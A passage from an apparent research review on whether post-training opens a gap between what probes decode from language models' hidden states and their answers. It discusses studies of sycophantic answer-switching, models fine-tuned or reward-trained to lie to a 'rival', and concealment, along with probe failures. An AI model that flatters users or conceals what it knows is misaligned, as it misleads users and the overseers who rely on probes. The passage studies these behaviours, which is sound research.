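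The sharper probabilities of tuned models also affect their wrong answers. Among errors that began with the wrong token, the average probability of that token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models. In the base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, and not size alone, makes large models confident in their wrong answers.

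A model can also miss an answer because it splits the probability among several names for it. In one example, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the first tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131. Their total of 0.490 exceeded the 0.312 for the first token of a wrong answer, but that wrong token was the most likely single token. Yeom and colleagues grouped the names before choosing an answer. This corrected 5.7% and 6.7% of the wrong-first-token errors in the two largest base models, and only 2.4% and 1.8% in their tuned versions, so splitting between names explains few of these errors.

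None of this measures a probe-answer gap, because the scores come from the output and not from a classifier on the hidden states. Yeom and colleagues did train probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be right. The AUROC at the last layer for the Qwen3.5 pairs was:

| Size | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.602 | 0.637 |
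| 2B | 0.691 | 0.716 |
| 4B | 0.750 | 0.798 |
| 9B | 0.844 | 0.835 |

The paper reports in its main text that the tuned model scored higher at all four sizes, by 0.08 on average. These figures from its appendix give an average lead of 0.025, with the tuned model scoring slightly lower at 9B. In the middle layers, its lead was 0.10 to 0.17. Either way, each probe had to predict a different set of mistakes, so a higher score for the tuned model does not show that it has more knowledge it fails to express.

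### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Post-training raised OLMo 2's answer accuracy on the binding task by 36 points, but it often worsens factual recall. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five matched pairs of base and tuned models 22,267 factual questions, and the tuned model scored 8 to 11 points lower in every pair. If the hidden states kept the facts, the gap would have widened by that much. But Huang and colleagues trained no probes, so the facts may just as well have become harder to extract.

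The prompt can determine whether answer accuracy rises or falls after tuning, even on the same kind of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues report a fall from 55.3% to 45.6%, while Yeom and colleagues report a rise from 31.7% to 32.8%. Both studies include TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues gave the base models text-completion prompts and the tuned models a chat template. Yeom and colleagues gave both the same short prompt, which suits a base model badly. With the same probe accuracies, a comparison of probe-answer gaps would favour the base model by about 11 points more using the first pair of figures than using the second.

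These two studies also seem to disagree about how highly a model ranks the right answer when it answers wrongly, but they examined different errors. Yeom and colleagues often find that the right answer still has a good share of the probability, while Huang and colleagues find that its token has dropped far down the ranking. Huang and colleagues looked inside Mistral 7B at errors with an average token probability of at least 95%, which leaves almost nothing for any other answer. Errors that confident make up between 5% and 16% of the tuned models' mistakes in their five pairs, so both findings can be true of one model.

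Probe results also conflict. Probes got worse after tuning in four of the five pairs that Lu and colleagues tested, and in OLMo 3 when Laubrock tested it on assorted facts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports the opposite for truth probes on OLMo-3 7B and 32B, where post-training lowered the error at every training set size. Its statements come from minimal pairs, such as two that differ only in whether a person served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps, and its largest training sets have a million labels, while Lu's have 47. With only 47, a probe's score depends heavily on how prominent the information is, and a small rearrangement of the hidden states can look like lost information. That may explain some of the difference, but given Laubrock's result, we can't assume it does.

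The effect also depends on the stage of training, mostly through what that stage rewards. Supervised fine-tuning on varied instructions helped OLMo 2 use information in its prompt. Rewarding working code did not protect that skill in Olmo 3, and its answers got worse. Rewarding correct arithmetic improved both the arithmetic of Yeung and Ramaswamy's model and the probe that judges it. In a Llama 3.1 8B lineage, Huang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning mainly made the model's choice of first token less varied, while preference training increased the chosen token's lead over the alternatives, making answers more confident without changing them.

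## Can training to please or to refuse create a new gap?

In most of the wrong answers discussed so far, the model missed a fact or picked the wrong name, and it would have done so whoever was asking. Post-training can produce another kind of mistake, called sycophancy. Because post-training rewards replies that people like, a model may answer a question correctly on its own but switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests one.

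Asking the same question twice, once plainly and once with the user's opinion added, helps distinguish ordinary errors from sycophantic ones. An ordinary error appears both times. If only the second answer is wrong, the model could produce the right one, and a probe may still find it in the hidden states. Post-training has created that gap between probe and answer only if the base model still answers correctly when the same opinion is added.

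### Models trained to answer wrongly

The clearest proof that training can create a gap comes from an artificial experiment. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models, from a 410-million-parameter Pythia to Mistral 7B, on twelve sets of two-option questions. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" but followed a wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the "Bob" labels marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

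The researchers trained probes on Alice prompts alone and tested them on Bob prompts, using

share recovered = (probe AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice prompts, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels. Both are scored against the correct answers. In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on easy Alice questions and tested on hard Bob questions. The best probe scored 0.79, which recovered about three quarters of the difference between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Without the jump in difficulty, the best method recovered 89% of the difference.

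The base models had no rule about Bob, so fine-tuning must have created this gap. Fine-tuning did not always succeed, though. On questions about capital cities, the models barely learned the wrong rule, and the floor (0.89) was almost as high as the ceiling (0.93). The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes matched the model's wrong answer instead of the truth.

### A probe that seems to lose the truth

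Mallen and colleagues pointed out that such probes can go wrong because the correct answer and the model's answer are the same in Alice prompts, so a probe could learn to predict either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* studies this ambiguity with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model replies in a letter code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't show which bit it reported.

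| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained on ally prompts gets the same labels whether the researcher means it to detect the bit or the expected answer. For rivals, the columns are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the bit is 1 minus its AUROC for the expected answer.

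The study trained Gemma 2 9B on this game with reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival on every test trial. At the final layer, the truth probe trained on ally prompts then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts and 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival prompts still detected the bit with an AUROC of 1.000 in all three training runs, so reward training hadn't erased or hidden the truth. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

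The illusion can appear without reward training. The study also gave an untouched Llama 3.1 8B model instructions to deceive rivals. Across 14 wordings, probes refitted on ally prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival prompts, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on ally prompts, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

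Refitted probes used to measure the gap must therefore be trained on examples that include the situations in which the model answers wrongly. A frozen probe is not necessarily safer. One trained to detect stated bits scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, while a refitted probe scored 1.000.

In the main game, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. The version with two numbers is some evidence against this, because a probe could not detect the bit until much later in the network. But all three attempts failed to train a model to lie to rivals about a bit it had to infer. Information that a probe can read may also have little influence on the model's answers. In the reward-trained Gemma model, pushing the hidden states along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals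 truthful.

### Do base models give in as well?

Ordinary post-training contains no rule about allies and rivals, and researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in assistants comes from it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave five matched pairs of models identical prompts containing misleading cues, such as a suggested answer, a wrongly labelled example or a fake earlier reply. They counted the cases where a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the cue's answer with it.

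| Family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five base models almost never changed a correct answer in response to the cue. The comparison uses counts rather than rates, so a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer answers to change, but that could hardly explain differences of 25 to 500 times. The prompt format might explain more, because the base models received the tuned models' chat format, and a model that handles this format poorly may also respond less to a cue inside it.

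Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about suggested answers. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions, and separated two quantities that determine whether an answer changes. The lead is how far the model's score for its own answer exceeds its score for the suggested one. The push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

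push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A suggested answer can win only if the suggestion reduces the original answer's lead by at least the full size of that lead. Suppose a suggestion reduces the lead by 1.5 units in both models of a pair. A base model with a lead of 1 changes its answer, while a tuned model with a lead of 4 does not.

Post-training made the median lead about 2 to 20 times larger. As a result, tuned models switched answers less often than their base models when the prompt included "I think the answer is X", even though the prompt pushed them toward X at least as strongly. The base models already gave more weight to some sources than others. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of sources, such as a professor and an unreliable stranger, in each lineage on each of four datasets. The base and released models ranked the pair the same way in 196 of 200 cases.

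Some of this apparent deference is priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is X" is not an endorsement, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation.

The layout of the prompt also affects how often models follow wrong claims. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed wrong claims by authorities 81% of the time in one layout and 72% in another, while the tuned version followed them 90% and 91% of the time. With other layouts and models, the rate fell as low as 34%.

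The difference between base and tuned models is clearer in conversation. Yao and colleagues let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They compared answers with similar leads. The base models abandoned at most about 20% of their correct answers at any level of certainty, except for Qwen 2.5's least certain answers, and almost none of their most certain ones. The released tuned models abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. The test excludes OLMo 2's base model because it stopped replying with a letter.

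This behaviour was present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe applied to Llama 3.1 8B, but increased it in OLMo 2, so neither stage alone accounts for it.

Pushback in conversation is therefore the best candidate for a gap that post-training creates. However, Yao and colleagues did not train probes. A probe would have an easy task here because the conversation already contains the model's first, correct answer. To show more than copying, the probe would have to outperform one that only reads back that answer.

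### Truth probes on answers that changed

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests probes on cases where a model changed its answer to suit the user. The model first answers a science or mathematics question from MMLU on its own, and the researchers treat that answer as its belief. They then ask again, adding a short biography of an expert who favours a particular option. If the model switches to the expert's option, they label the reply a sycophantic lie. They pair each lie with a reply to the same question and biography in which the expert favours the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the expert in both replies, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement.

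Llama 3.3 70B Instruct changed its answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and did so less often when it had been more confident. Some of these "lies" may be closer to reasonable doubt, since the original answer was tentative and an expert disagreed with it.

The researchers trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements, covering definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction, and tested them on the sycophantic answers. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the tuned versions. Two Qwen 2.5 pairs showed a similar drop only under stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small.

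The drop means that a probe trained on ordinary statements works less well on sycophantic answers, but the tuned model may still distinguish those answers from sincere ones. In the tuned 70B model, a probe trained on the sycophancy data itself reached an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did about as well as the specialised ones.

A small change in direction is enough to produce such a drop. If the hidden states spread out equally in all directions around their two averages, then

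AUROC = Φ(d′ × cos θ ÷ √2)

where θ is the angle between the probe's weights and the line joining the two averages, and d′ is again the separation, here between sycophantic and sincere answers. Suppose the ideal probe has an AUROC of 0.99 both before and after post-training, so that d′ stays at 3.29. An AUROC of 0.74 then corresponds to an angle of 74°, 0.62 to 82° and 0.59 to 84°. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees accounts for the whole drop without any loss of information. Real hidden states are more stretched in some directions than others, so the angles are only illustrative.

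The paper suggests that this reorganisation may explain why tuned models are more sycophantic. But it doesn't report how often the base models switch on these questions, so it doesn't show that the change in the probes came with a change in the answers. It also doesn't establish how the probe-answer gap changed, because its probes classify replies as sincere or not, rather than identifying the right option.

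### How the user's opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examines how a stated opinion changes a model's answer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the opinion begins to affect the last token's hidden state around layer 12, and the model starts retrieving an answer at layer 17. A few early attention heads carry the opinion. The researchers selected questions on which the model always agreed with the opinion, then replaced the outputs of four of these heads with those from a prompt without the opinion. This reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

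To test whether post-training had created this mechanism, they repeated the experiment on the base model. A base model has no settled convention about who "I" and "you" are, so the usual wording, "I believe the answer is (B)", would have made the test unfair. They instead inserted "The answer is (B)." and ended the prompt with "The answer is (". The tuned model received the same wording inside its chat template.

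Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models. The late heads, which retrieve answers, hardly changed. The average effect of the ten strongest early heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116, on a scale where 1 means that replacing a head's output fully restores the original answer.

The doubling probably overstates the change. The researchers picked those ten heads for their strength in the tuned model, which favours that model. Across all the early heads, the tuned model's effects rose by 1.33 for each unit in the base model. The chat template also differed between the two models. The comparison used only questions that worked for both, so it left out any question on which only the tuned model gave in.

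A probe can miss the right answer even when the retrieval path is unchanged. Probes on the late heads decoded the correct option when the prompt contained no user opinion, but decoded the user's option when the user favored a wrong one. This suggests that the opinion had redirected retrieval before the correct answer reached the last token. A probe at the last token might then find no gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy, even if the correct answer is still readable elsewhere in the prompt.

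Pushback that doesn't name an alternative answer involves a different set of heads, several of which carry the original correct answer and appear to suppress it.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models register the user's error and agree regardless. In twelve open models, the heads that responded most to the difference between true and false statements had a median overlap of 67% with those that responded most to the difference between correct and incorrect user opinions. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The same test is less informative for Qwen3 8B because its accuracy was about chance, at 50%, both before and after.

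*Tracing mechanisms* objects that Pandey found these heads by comparing correct with incorrect opinions, so the heads probably track truth rather than the opinion. That would fit the Gemma result, in which the heads helped the model resist a wrong opinion. It would also mean that the two papers describe different parts of the same process.

Post-training can also reduce sycophancy with little change in what a probe detects. Pandey used DPO to cut sycophantic agreement by 93% in Mistral 7B and 46% in Gemma 2 2B. When probes were trained to judge facts and tested on detecting sycophancy, or the reverse, their AUROC changed by at most 0.05 after DPO. If probe accuracy on the correct answers was equally stable, the gap between probe and answer accuracy under pressure must have narrowed because the answers improved.

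### Refusals

Refusal training can create a gap more simply, because a model gets no credit for a question it declines, even if its hidden states contain the answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that withheld information often stays linearly decodable. They also found that probes trained on base models sometimes transfer to the tuned versions, even though Du and colleagues found that post-training changes the refusal direction far more than the truth direction.

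## Which explanations does each result rule out?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows when a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy exists, but it doesn't show what causes the gap. There are at least seven possible explanations, and most fit more than one result of the comparison.

### How a probe and an answer can disagree

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to classify the disagreements. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older base models, on questions with two possible answers, and compared the probability that the probe and the model each gave to the right one. They distinguished three patterns:

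- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model does better on others.

| Questions | GPT-2 XL: answers | GPT-2 XL: probe | GPT-J: answers | GPT-J: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no search queries (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
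| Science exams (SciQ) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True and false factual claims (CREAK) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions between the two were rare. The "deception" pattern was common only on CREAK, where the models' answers were about as accurate as guessing. Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would change that result.

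The paper keeps the word "deception" to match earlier papers and makes no claim about intentions. Neither model had post-training, so neither had been rewarded for hiding an answer. A confident disagreement between the probe and the model's answer therefore doesn't show what caused it.

### Imitating human errors

People write many false things, and a base model may repeat them. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest said you will have seven years of bad luck.

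Larger models fit their training text better, so if models imitate that text, larger ones should repeat more misconceptions. This was true of the 2021 models, where the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues had kept many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the trend might have come from some quirk of wording instead. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.

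If the base model is imitating its training text, the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy in matched pairs should be large on the misconceptions and small on the trivia versions. A probe might still find the right answer, because the training text also contains accurate statements. Post-training can shrink the gap by rewarding the accurate answer over the familiar one.

Clean training text would not remove all errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn a base model into a judge that accepts any candidate whose probability exceeds a fixed cut-off. They test the judge on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that, approximately,

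share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of candidates that the judge misclassifies

When wrong candidates far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated, a model that judges 95% of the candidates correctly writes correct answers at most 90% of the time, although both accuracies come from the same output probabilities. Someone who compared a truth probe with free-text answers could mistake this difference for hidden knowledge. The difference may shrink in the tuned model, because post-training can break the calibration that the bound depends on or teach the model to say "I don't know".

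### Pleasing and concealing

Post-training may reward answers that people like or that sound sure. If so, there should be no gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy in the base model and a gap in the tuned one, mostly where the truth is unwelcome. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests something similar with 1,200 scenarios, each in three versions where the truth about some feature is positive, negative or unknown. It doesn't need a probe, because it compares what an assistant claims with the belief implied by its output probabilities, before and after RLHF. It reports that RLHF can make assistants more prone to claims that disregard the truth.

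Deliberate concealment is a stronger claim because it requires that post-training taught the model to use the right answer in order to avoid giving it. It also predicts a gap only in the tuned model, and only in situations where training rewarded the wrong answer. The fine-tuned models that answered wrongly for "Bob" show that training can produce this pattern. Comparing a matched pair of base and tuned models can't by itself distinguish concealment from pleasing, because both predict a gap only in the tuned model.

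### Thresholds, formats and decoding

If the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy comes from a misplaced cut-off, one cut-off fitted on other questions should close it. The right cut-off depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Villuri and colleagues reused a cut-off with a different wording, accuracy was 77–83% if the margins had a similar offset under the two wordings, and 63–75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. If the problem is a poor readout, meaning the output scores miss information in the hidden states, no cut-off will close the gap. Post-training can create or repair either problem.

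A model may also misunderstand the form of the question. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six model families on pairs of sentences in 101 languages, first by comparing the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then by asking the model directly which sentence was correct. For the largest model in each family, the base versions averaged 81.9% by probability and 70.1% when asked, and the tuned versions averaged 78.3% and 69.6%. The base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 80.9% to 54.5%, while that of Gemma 4 31B scored about 85% on both. Neither method uses a probe, so a large difference can come from the question alone. If this explanation is right, a different format should shrink the gap, which the crossed design tests.

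Decoding word by word is another possible cause, because a model that starts with the wrong word may never reach the right answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 instruction-tuned models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

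The hint also gives away part of the answer, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had the fact. But the models continued a correct start with more confidence than a wrong start of the same type and probability. The hint corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the right token had ranked second to fifth, and under a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand. Sok and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show whether tuning changes this weakness.

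The word-by-word explanation has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the model gives the right complete answer the highest probability but misses it because it chooses one token at a time. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by choosing the sampled answer with the highest total probability, which raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 22.3%. In the strong form, writing an answer is harder than judging one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave tuned models lists of integers and simple rules, such as "is even". Qwen2.5-7B judged the numbers perfectly one at a time, but when it had to write out all those that fit, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly included numbers, was only 0.70 out of 1. The word-by-word explanation predicts a gap between probe and answer accuracy in both base and tuned models on open answers, and a much smaller gap on single-token choices.

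### Learning the task from the probe's labels

A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model often gets only a bare question. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs. This removed the probe's advantage on two of the three question sets. The fine-tuned model's answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ.

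The random-label control from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) detects a probe that can fit anything, but not one that learns to use information the model doesn't use. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the hidden states of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. In an OLMo 3 32B network with random weights, a probe found the right sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing and for a probe trained on shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were still right 11% of the time.

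The network's architecture carries a trace of the disturbance forward, and the probe learns from the labels what that trace means. Running the probe on an untrained network is a useful extra control, because such a network has no learned knowledge that its answers could fail to reflect. If the labels explain the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy, the gap should appear in both the base and instruction-tuned models and shrink once the language model learns from the same examples.

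### The explanations and the outcomes

| Explanation | Gap only in the base model | Gap only in the tuned model | Gap in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human errors | Possible, if tuning corrected them | Possible only if the tuning data contain errors | Possible |
| Pleasing or sounding sure | Ruled out | Possible | Can't explain the base model's gap |
| Concealment learned in post-training | Ruled out | Possible | Can't explain the base model's gap |
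| Misplaced threshold or poor readout | Possible, if tuning repaired it | Possible, if tuning caused it | Possible |
| Misunderstood format | Possible, if tuning taught the format | Possible, if the prompt is unfamiliar to the tuned model | Possible |
| Word-by-word decoding | Possible only if tuning improved how answers begin | Possible only if tuning changed how answers begin | Expected on open answers |
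| Probe learned the task from its labels | Possible, if tuning taught the model the same task | Possible, if tuning made the labels easier to learn | Expected |

If both models have a gap but one gap is larger, the last column applies, and the difference between the gaps needs a separate explanation.

### A gap found only in the base model

A gap that exists only before post-training supports the strongest conclusions of the three outcomes. The argument has four premises:

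1. Under a fair test, a probe on the base model is more accurate than the base model's answers.
2. Under the same test, the probe and the answers are equally accurate in the tuned model, because the answers caught up.
3. The developer finished the base model before starting post-training.
4. The two models have the same architecture, and both write one token at a time.

Premises 1 and 3 show that the gap existed before post-training, so post-training did not cause it. This rules out pleasing and concealment as causes of that gap, although post-training may still cause other gaps. Premises 1, 2 and 4 show that nothing the two models share is enough to produce the gap. Tuning can therefore remove it, which rules out fixed limits such as the architecture being unable to express what its middle layers contain.

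Premise 1 applies only to the test in question. The released OLMo 3 32B base model answered the disturbed-sentence question with 89.6% accuracy when Rubin and colleagues disturbed its first layer, but with 37.7% accuracy when they disturbed a slightly later one. A large gap in one setting therefore doesn't show that the model is generally unable to answer.

Establishing premise 2 takes many questions, because it is harder to show that a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is absent than to show that one exists. Suppose we test the tuned model on 1,000 questions, and only the probe is right on 60 of them, while only the answer is right on 50. The gap is 1 point, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 3, which excludes any important gap. With 48 questions and counts of 6 and 5, the gap is 2 points and the interval runs from about −11 to 16, so the gap could be as large as many that researchers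 report.

Premise 3 is weaker for recent models than for old ones. The base version of Olmo 3 was already trained on instruction data, so a gap between its probe accuracy and answer accuracy could come from assistant-like text. Testing a checkpoint from before that stage would show whether it does. Premise 4 is the safest, as long as both tests use the same prompt format.

The argument does little to rule out imitation, a misunderstood format, a misplaced threshold or a probe that learned from its labels. Post-training can remove each of these causes by teaching the model, respectively, accurate answers to common misconceptions, the habit of answering a question, a better balance between YES and NO, and the task that the probe learned from its labels. Word-by-word decoding also remains a possible explanation in a limited form, because tuning can improve the choice of first word without changing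 how the model writes.

If imitation causes the gap between the base model's probe accuracy and answer accuracy, the gap should be much smaller on ordinary trivia than on misconceptions. If the format causes it, worked examples should help the base model. If the threshold causes it, a fitted cut-off should help. Fine-tuning the base model on the probe's own labels tests the remaining explanation.

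### How a base-only gap can mislead

In the invented results below, the base model always has a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy, and the tuned model never does. The first row is the only one where tuning simply made the model express information it already had.

| What happened (invented) | Base: probe | Base: answers | Tuned: probe | Tuned: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers caught up | 85% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
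| The probe got worse | 85% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| The questions became too easy | 90% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Tuning taught the tested facts | 70% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| A new cause acts outside the test | 85% | 65% | 85% | 85% |

The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy can close because the probe gets worse, which does nothing to improve the answers users get. Chen and Jumelet's two output measures show a similar effect. Between the base and tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B, accuracy by probability fell from 85.6% to 76.1% and accuracy when asked fell from 84.4% to 82.3%, so the first measure lost its advantage even though the answers became less accurate. The change of prompt format may account for part of the fall. Lu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B with an actual probe, and its gap nearly closed with no change in its answers.

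If the probe and the tuned model's answers both score 100%, the gap between them has closed on these questions, but the model may still not express everything a probe could find on harder ones. Adding harder questions until both scores drop below 100% would help test this.

If the post-training data contain the tested facts, answer accuracy may rise because the model learned those facts during post-training. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) gives some reason to think that this is uncommon on a large scale. It reports that models learn new facts through fine-tuning much more slowly than examples that fit what they already know, and that they tend to hallucinate more as they learn the new facts. New learning is a greater risk with a popular benchmark, whose questions may occur many times in the tuning data. A researcher with access to the data can remove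 those questions.

The last row is identical to the first because the test doesn't trigger the new cause. For example, tuning might correct misconceptions and also teach the model to give in when a user disagrees. A test without a disagreeing user would find no gap, even though the tuned model has one when users disagree. Two causes can also cancel within one test if tuning adds wrong answers on some questions and probe errors on others. This can be detected by counting the questions where both the probe and the answer were right, only the probe was, only the answer was, or neither was, but not from the gap alone.

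### A gap in a base model, with no tuned model tested

Many studies find a gap in a base model but never test its tuned version. Their results support the conclusion that post-training isn't necessary for a gap, but they don't show that post-training can't produce one. A gap found in the base model but not in its tuned version would support a much stronger conclusion.

A gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy in a base model does not rule out a limit that tuning cannot remove. The gap might come from the model's architecture, its training text or the test, and only measuring the tuned model can show whether tuning removes it. A large gap in a base model is therefore poor evidence of whether the assistant made from that model has one too.

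### A gap found only after post-training

If the base model's answers match the probe and the tuned model's don't, neither the shared architecture nor errors in the pretraining text are enough to explain the gap, so something in post-training contributed. Pretraining may still have supplied part of the mechanism, as it did for the attention heads that carry a user's opinion in Llama 3.1 8B.

Concealment predicts this outcome, but so do several ordinary causes. Post-training may have moved the threshold, made the model refuse, or taught it errors from the training examples. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a study by Shi and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know". Probes fitted on the base model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions after the fine-tuning. If the base model had expressed its uncertainty well, the fine-tuning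 would have created a new gap without any reward for hiding information.

A gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy could also appear after tuning because the labels became easier for the probe to predict, with no loss in answer accuracy. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained five models to give wrong answers. Probes then separated honest from dishonest conditions with an AUROC 0.16 to 0.28 higher than in the untuned models, whose best scores were 0.73 to 0.84. The study does not rule out that the probes detected traces of the fine-tuning itself.

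To show concealment, a study would also need to find that the errors occur only where a wrong answer was rewarded, that a fitted cut-off does not remove them, and that changing the information the probe finds changes the answer. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a developer who has not yet caught a model deceiving may also lack the labelled examples of deception needed to train a suitable probe.

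### A gap in both models

If both models show a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy, post-training was not the gap's only source, and this particular tuning did not remove it. This outcome is the least informative of the three because every explanation except pleasing and concealment can account for the gap in both models. Pleasing and concealment may still contribute to the tuned model's gap. For example, tuning could correct the base model's threshold but also teach the model to please users, leaving a gap of the same size with a different cause.

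Suppose that in each model, the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong on 20% of the questions. If these two sets of questions were unrelated, they would share about 4% of all questions. An overlap close to 20% suggests that the tuned model inherited the gap from the base model, though hard questions raise the overlap whatever the cause. If fitting a cut-off closes the gap in the base model but not in the tuned one, the gaps have different causes.

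Reasoning before answering sometimes closes a gap that remains after one round of tuning. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered 90.2% of Villuri and colleagues' logic questions correctly, while a probe on the model without reasoning reached 89.8%. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reasoning let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

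### How far one result should shift belief

Most results make an explanation more or less likely without excluding it. The size of the shift depends on how probable the result is under each explanation. Take two of them, imitation of human errors and word-by-word decoding, with these invented probabilities for what a matched comparison on open questions would find:

| Result (all figures invented) | If imitation is the main cause | If word-by-word decoding is the main cause |
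|---|---|---|
| Gap only in the base model | 40% | 10% |
| Gap only in the tuned model | 5% | 5% |
| Gap in both | 35% | 75% |
| No gap in either | 20% | 10% |

Bayes' rule says that

odds after the result = odds before × (probability under imitation ÷ probability under decoding)

If a researcher considers only these two explanations and thinks them equally likely, a gap only in the base model multiplies the odds of imitation by 40 ÷ 10 = 4, raising its probability from 50% to 80%. For someone who started at 20%, the probability would rise to 50%. A gap in both models multiplies the odds by 35 ÷ 75, or about 0.47, which lowers a starting probability of 50% to 32%. A gap only in the tuned model doesn't change the probability, because it is equally improbable under both explanations.

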